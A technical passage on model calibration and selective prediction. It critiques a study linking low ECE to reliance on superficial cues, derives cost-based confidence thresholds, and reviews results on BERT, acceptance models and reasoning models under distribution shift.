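Even when everyone agrees on a label, a model can predict it from superficial cues. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, claim that models with a lower ECE rely more on such cues. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and BART on eight tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA), question types (TREC), news topics (AG News), and emotion, hate, irony and sentiment in tweets.

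Bihani and Rayz detect superficial cues by combining two kinds of evidence. The first is which words influenced the prediction, which they measure with a method called integrated gradients. The method starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real text, and adds up how strongly each word affects the model's output along the way. They keep the three most influential words.

The second is how closely each word *w* goes with each label *y* in the dataset:

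$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

If half of all reviews are positive and 90% of the occurrences of "awesome" are in those reviews, the logarithm is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. Multiplying by *p(w, y)*, which reflects how often the word and label occur together, gives common words a higher score than rare ones with the same association. The 5% of words with the highest scores for each label are its cues. A prediction is cue-based if the words that influenced it most are also cues for the predicted label.

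This method cannot distinguish superficial cues from good evidence. The word "awesome" is a sound reason to call a review positive, and Bihani and Rayz accept that words such as "President" can be genuine signs of world news. They also find that some models made fewer cue-based predictions after fine-tuning than before, especially on CoLA. Before fine-tuning, a model has not learned the task and cannot have learned its shortcuts, so the measure must count some cases in which influential words merely happen to be common ones.

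### Testing the claim

If lower ECE went with more reliance on cues, the two would be negatively correlated across the five models on each task. These correlations come from the figures that Bihani and Rayz publish:

| Task | Cue-based predictions (%) | ECE (points) | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 51–67 | 11–22 | −0.74 |
| Hate | 92–95 | 36–48 | +0.32 |
| Irony | 72–86 | 14–35 | +0.21 |
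| SST-2 | 84–89 | 44–47 | −0.43 |
| AG News | 92–97 | 1 | none (all equal) |
| Emotion | 68–79 | 3–11 | +0.24 |
| Sentiment in tweets | 73–85 | 2–9 | −0.31 |
| TREC | 85–97 | 2–39 | +0.40 |

The correlation is negative on three tasks and positive on four, but none of the seven correlations is distinguishable from chance. With only five models, that would require an absolute value above about 0.88.

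Bihani and Rayz base their claim partly on the ratio of a model's F1 score to its share of cue-based predictions, and treat a low ratio as a sign of reliance on cues. Poor performance on the task also lowers the ratio. On irony, BERT and RoBERTa had the lowest ratios and the lowest ECE, which seems to fit the claim. But their F1 scores, calculated by multiplying the ratio by the cue share, were only 39 and 34, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. BERT also had the smallest share of cue-based predictions of the five models.

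The ECE figures for the two-label tasks are doubtful too. On SST-2, all five models had an ECE of 44 to 47 points with F1 scores of 90 to 95. If a model is right 95% of the time, overconfidence can add at most 5 points to its ECE. General underconfidence isn't a plausible explanation either, because even if such a model gave every answer the two-label minimum confidence of 50%, its ECE would be only 45 points, less than the 47 reported for DeBERTa.

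A likely explanation is that Bihani and Rayz used the probability of the positive label instead of the model's confidence in its predicted label. Guo and colleagues use the positive-label probability when they discuss two-label classifiers, so the two quantities are easy to confuse. When a model is 97% sure that a review is negative, its positive-label probability is 3%. If its accuracy is 95%, the gap appears to be 92 points. For positive predictions made with the same confidence, the gap would be only 2 points, so if the two kinds of prediction are equally common, the average is 47. All four two-label tasks have a high ECE, which fits this explanation. On the other four tasks, one correlation is negative, two are positive and one is undefined.

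ECE penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence, because the usual formula counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in both directions. Bihani and Rayz use this formula, but they also write that ECE does not penalise answers that are accurate but underconfident. A bin with few predictions adds little to the total, which may be why DeBERTa's ECE on TREC was only 3 points even though many of its predictions were underconfident. BERT's ECE on TREC was 39 points, and its F1 score was about 73. If its accuracy was similar, overconfidence could explain at most 27 of the 39 points, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

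These problems don't undermine the more modest point that a low ECE is no evidence that a model's predictions rest on sound reasons. On AG News, more than nine in ten predictions were cue-based, the F1 scores were 94 to 95, and ECE was 1 point. On hate speech, the share of cue-based predictions was about as high, but the F1 scores were only 61 to 63. Relying on cues is harmless as long as they point to the right label, and the low ECE on AG News reflects only that they usually did.

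Suppose 95% of the training examples containing a certain word have the same label, and a model learns to predict that label with 95% confidence whenever the word appears. The model will be well calibrated on held-out texts from the same source, where the word is just as reliable. But if only 60% of the texts containing the word have that label in another source, the model will be 35 percentage points overconfident there. More test data from the original source would not reveal the problem.

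Bihani and Rayz tested their models only in-domain, so they did not observe such a failure. T5 showed one, with an ECE of 8 points on MNLI but 37 on HANS, where words shared by the premise and hypothesis are often a misleading cue.

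## Using confidence to decide when to accept an answer

Someone who cannot check every answer can use selective prediction, where a classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and a person handles the remaining cases. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the error rate too. In the earlier example of a hundred predictions, 72 of the 80 with 95% confidence were right, so a threshold of 90% gives a coverage of 80% and an error rate of 10%. Accepting all hundred gives an error rate of 15%.

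### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 10, passing a case to a person costs 1, and a right answer costs nothing. Accepting an answer that is right with probability *p* costs 10(1 − *p*) on average, so accepting is at least as cheap as passing when

$$10\,(1-p) \le 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge 0.9.$$

In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of passing / cost of a mistake), so if the person's time cost 2 instead of 1, it would be 80%. This is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same trade-off for testing language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than *t* confident. For *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, which matches the costs above, because a right answer saves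 1 compared with passing and a wrong one costs 9 more.

The 10% limit applies to each accepted answer, including those nearest the threshold, and not to the average error rate. If four fifths of the accepted answers are wrong 1% of the time and the fifth nearest the threshold are wrong 46% of the time, the overall error rate is 10%. But accepting an answer from that last fifth has an expected loss of 4.6, compared with 1 for passing it on.

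The rule needs the real probability of being right, but the user sees only the model's confidence. If answers with 92% confidence are right 75% of the time, accepting them leads to an average loss of 2.5 per answer. T5's answers on HANS had a mean confidence of 92% and were right 55% of the time, so accepting answers like those would lead to an average loss of 4.5. Underconfidence is also wasteful, but less so. If a user passes on answers because their confidence is only 85%, when they are right 95% of the time, the user loses 1 per answer instead of an average of 0.5.

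Miscalibration does harm only when it moves an answer across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that someone with a threshold of 80% doesn't need to know whether the probability is 88% or 96%. If the threshold is 90%, four points of overconfidence would cause an answer at 91% to be wrongly accepted, but not one at 99%. ECE averages over all confidence levels, so it can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is at the threshold.

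### Accepting the most confident half

A user with time to check half the cases can accept the more confident half without setting a confidence threshold. This only requires that right answers generally rank above wrong ones. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence would ruin calibration but leave the same half accepted. However, the user controls coverage, the share of answers accepted, but not the error rate, which may be much higher on new data.

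With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the ranking. If *d* is the difference between the two logits, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}},$$

which is higher for a larger *d* whatever the temperature *T*. Temperature scaling can still move an answer across a fixed threshold. A temperature of 1.73, for example, lowers a confidence of 95% to 85%, so the answer no longer passes at 90%. With more than two classes it can also change the order, as in the earlier example with four labels.

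In practice such changes help little. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a ranking of answers by confidence falls short of a perfect one. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of cases without a mistake. At a higher coverage *c*, its best possible accuracy is 0.8/*c*. On three image networks, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging reorders the answers. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against histogram binning, which gives all answers within an interval the same confidence and so leaves the user no way to choose among them.

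### BERT on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions

Miscalibration can still make a ranking less reliable if it varies between kinds of cases. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, showed this with BERT-base. They fine-tuned it on SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase from a given Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which include trivia and questions about news articles. BERT correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of those from four of the other datasets, and 18% of those from the fifth, SearchQA.

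When BERT's confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. If both kinds were equally common at that confidence, 62.5% of the answers would be right, and BERT would look almost perfectly calibrated on the mix, even though its confidence was 20 points too low on SQuAD and 15 points too high on the unfamiliar questions. Anyone ranking the mixed answers by confidence would therefore accept too many answers to unfamiliar questions.

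Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It is a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. Its inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 from a third dataset, different from the unfamiliar one in the test. The table shows the percentage of questions that each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairings of the other datasets:

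| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's confidence | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| BERT's confidence, after adding the third dataset to its training | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Acceptance model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Acceptance model, trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| BERT's confidence, averaged over 30 passes with dropout | 57.5 | 29.6 |
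| Acceptance model with dropout, trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 60.0 | 35.0 |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9 | 66.6 |

BERT was right on about 60% of the mixed questions, so even with a perfect ranking it could answer only 75% of them (0.60/0.80) at 80% accuracy. The acceptance model closed less than a third of the gap between plain confidence and that limit. Averaging over dropout did slightly better without a second model, but takes 30 times as much computing per question.

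Overall accuracy was 80%, but it differed greatly between sources. With plain confidence, BERT was right on 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered and 58% of the unfamiliar ones. The acceptance model raised accuracy on the unfamiliar questions only to 60%. It gained coverage mainly by answering more SQuAD questions, so if its threshold were used on unfamiliar questions alone, about four in ten accepted answers would be wrong.

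Part of its advantage came from using passage length as an input. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, a loss of more than half its lead over plain confidence. Passages differ greatly in length between the datasets, so length partly shows which dataset a question belongs to. It may be less useful where familiar and unfamiliar texts are equally long. Recognising unfamiliar questions is not enough alone. With a model trained only to do that, BERT could answer 37.9% of questions at 80% accuracy, fewer than with plain confidence, because the model rejected many unfamiliar questions that BERT would have got right.

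When all the test questions came from a single source, plain confidence did about as well as the acceptance model. When Kamath and colleagues had 2,000 labelled questions from the unfamiliar test source, adding them to BERT's training data worked better than using them to train an acceptance model. On SearchQA, the added training data raised BERT's accuracy from 18% to 60%.

### Alternatives to plain confidence on 17 datasets

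Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared plain confidence with six alternatives on natural language inference, duplicate detection and question answering, using BERT-base. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The table gives results for five of the seven methods after training on three of the datasets. Of the two acceptance models, one uses text lengths, the label probabilities and the predicted label, and the other is a second BERT that takes the text as input.

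| Trained on | Tested | Plain confidence | Dropout, 30 passes | Label smoothing | Acceptance model, simple inputs | Acceptance model, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | In-domain | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| | Out-of-domain | 23.3 | 23.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 34.7 |
| | Adversarial | 32.4 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.7 |
| MNLI | In-domain | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| | Out-of-domain | 16.5 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 14.2 | 26.1 |
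| | Adversarial | 28.4 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| QQP | In-domain | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| | Out-of-domain | 31.7 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 38.3 |
| | Adversarial | 60.9 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 60.3 |

No method consistently beat plain confidence by a considerable margin. Most of the in-domain gains were under a point. Dropout had the largest gain in the table, on QQP, but did slightly worse than plain confidence on SNLI's out-of-domain data. In the paper's tables, some alternatives matched or slightly beat plain confidence on the adversarial data, such as label smoothing after training on SNLI, although Varshney and colleagues write that none did.

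The adversarial paraphrases are pairs with similar wording, which mislead BERT even when it is confident. None of the confidence scores helped much on them. The average error rate was over 60% with every method, compared with 50% for guessing between two labels.

On a set of inference pairs drawn from dialogue, the acceptance model with simple inputs cut the average in-domain error from 7.4% to 3.9%, one of the larger gains. This worked because its inputs included the predicted label, and BERT was right in 94% of the cases where it predicted entailment but 76% of those where it predicted neutral. A user could get some of the same benefit by setting a stricter threshold for the less reliable label.

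The acceptance model that read the full text was worse than plain confidence in almost every test. Chen and colleagues had more success with a similar T5 model in the same year, but on one dataset they trained it on 78,741 held-out examples. Varshney and colleagues' results also fit those of Kamath and colleagues, who found that an acceptance model helped when familiar and unfamiliar texts were mixed. Varshney and colleagues did not mix the two, and they trained their acceptance models only on in-domain examples.

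### Reasoning models fitted on one source and tested on another

Two studies from 2026 tested calibration under distribution shift in much newer models, which reason at length before answering. Zollo and colleagues corrected the confidence of nine such models without using labels. They had each model answer every question twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed, since a model's answers tend to agree more often when they are right. They also scored each response, using either the average probability of its tokens or a small classifier that predicts agreement from the model's internal state. They then measured how often answers agreed at each level of the score and used that rate as the confidence. Once fitted, the method needs only one answer per question.

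For maths, they fitted the correction on one of two problem sets and tested it on the same set or the other. For question answering, they did this with three sets on science and general knowledge. The average ECEs were:

| Confidence | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | Question answering, same set | Question answering, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
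| Token probabilities, corrected | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| Learned score, corrected | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 |

The uncorrected figures hardly change because only the data used for the correction shifted. On maths, the correction fitted to token probabilities made the results worse overall on the other set. Measuring agreement among 100 answers to each new question needs no fitting, so its performance did not degrade, but generating that many answers takes far too much computation for many uses.

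They also fitted corrections on some languages and tested them on others, using maths problems in eight languages. ECE was 7.6 points with the learned score and 13.5 points without correction. The closest in-domain comparison is 4.6 points, for the learned score on maths as a whole.

The same experiments show why setting a threshold and ranking answers can require different methods. Across all in-domain tests, corrected token probabilities had a lower ECE than the learned score (6.9 points against 8.3). But the learned score was better for choosing which answers to keep, because it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one in 68.5% of comparisons, against 64.7% for the corrected token probabilities.

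Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state a confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Reinforcement learning rewarded the first for matching the share of 32 attempts that were right, and the second for matching whether that particular answer was right. The training data were 30,000 maths problems. They tested the second confidence on other maths problems and on three unfamiliar sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). "Ordinary" refers to models rewarded only for right answers:

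| Test questions | 7B: CALIBER accuracy | 7B: ordinary ECE | 7B: CALIBER ECE | 30B: CALIBER accuracy | 30B: ordinary ECE | 30B: CALIBER ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (in-domain) | 78.0 | 21.1 | 2.8 | 81.7 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 38.2 | 60.9 | 9.3 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0 | 31.7 | 8.2 | 57.0 | 41.8 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 94.2 | 39.9 |

CALIBER improved calibration everywhere, but calibration was still usually worse on shifted data, as it was for BERT in 2020. ECE was low in-domain and more than twice as high in five of the six shifted tests. The exception was the larger model's test on GPQA, where confidence fell along with accuracy. The in-domain ECE figures are slightly too low, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths problems to choose which stage of training to keep.

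In-domain ECE was also a poor guide to calibration in other domains. With the two training targets swapped, the 7B model had an ECE of 2.4 points on maths, a little lower than CALIBER's, but 52.9 on SimpleQA. Under an alternative method, the 30B model stated its confidence only before reasoning, and its ECE was 2.3 on maths and 75.6 on SimpleQA. Its accuracy and ECE together imply a mean confidence of 80% to 81% on all four sets, and on maths its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If nearly all its confidences were close to that average, a threshold of 75% would accept almost every answer and a threshold of 90% would accept almost none.

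A high ECE does not show how badly a particular threshold will fail. On SimpleQA, CALIBER's mean confidence in wrong answers was 34% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger, so a 90% threshold would have rejected more than half of them. But there were 19 wrong answers for every right one, so even if only a small fraction of the wrong answers passed, they could outnumber the right ones.

### Checking a threshold on new data

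Some thresholds carry over to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers and applied them to another, and error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), however, two models answered none of the science questions in ARC when their thresholds had been set on the exam questions of MMLU. Results on the old data cannot show whether a threshold will carry over, so the user needs to label a random sample of the new data.

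A small sample is enough to detect a serious failure. If a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong, a random 50 of them will contain more than five mistakes over 99% of the time. Distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 13% takes several hundred answers. The method in the ARC experiment accepts answers only when the labelled examples support a statistical guarantee on errors. Using labels from the new source alone, it accepted no answers with fewer than 50 examples, but accepted answers to 27.7% of the questions with 50 examples and 70.4% with 500. When the shift was from one set of general-knowledge questions to another, it accepted no answers however many labels it had, so a sample may also show that no threshold is good enough.

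If the threshold is based on costs, some of the labelled answers should come from just above it, because those answers may be wrong too often to accept even when the overall error rate looks acceptable. If the new data come from several sources, the error rate should be measured separately for each. In the mixed test, BERT's overall accuracy of 80% combined 92% on one source with 58% on the other. The same labelled sample can show whether a more complicated confidence score works better than the plain one. Varshney and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that it does.

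If the model is overconfident on the sample but its more confident answers are still right more often, a higher threshold or a new temperature may be enough. If its more confident answers are not right more often, no threshold will help, and the labels are better used for further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's confidences, so the new threshold has to be checked on examples that were not used for training.
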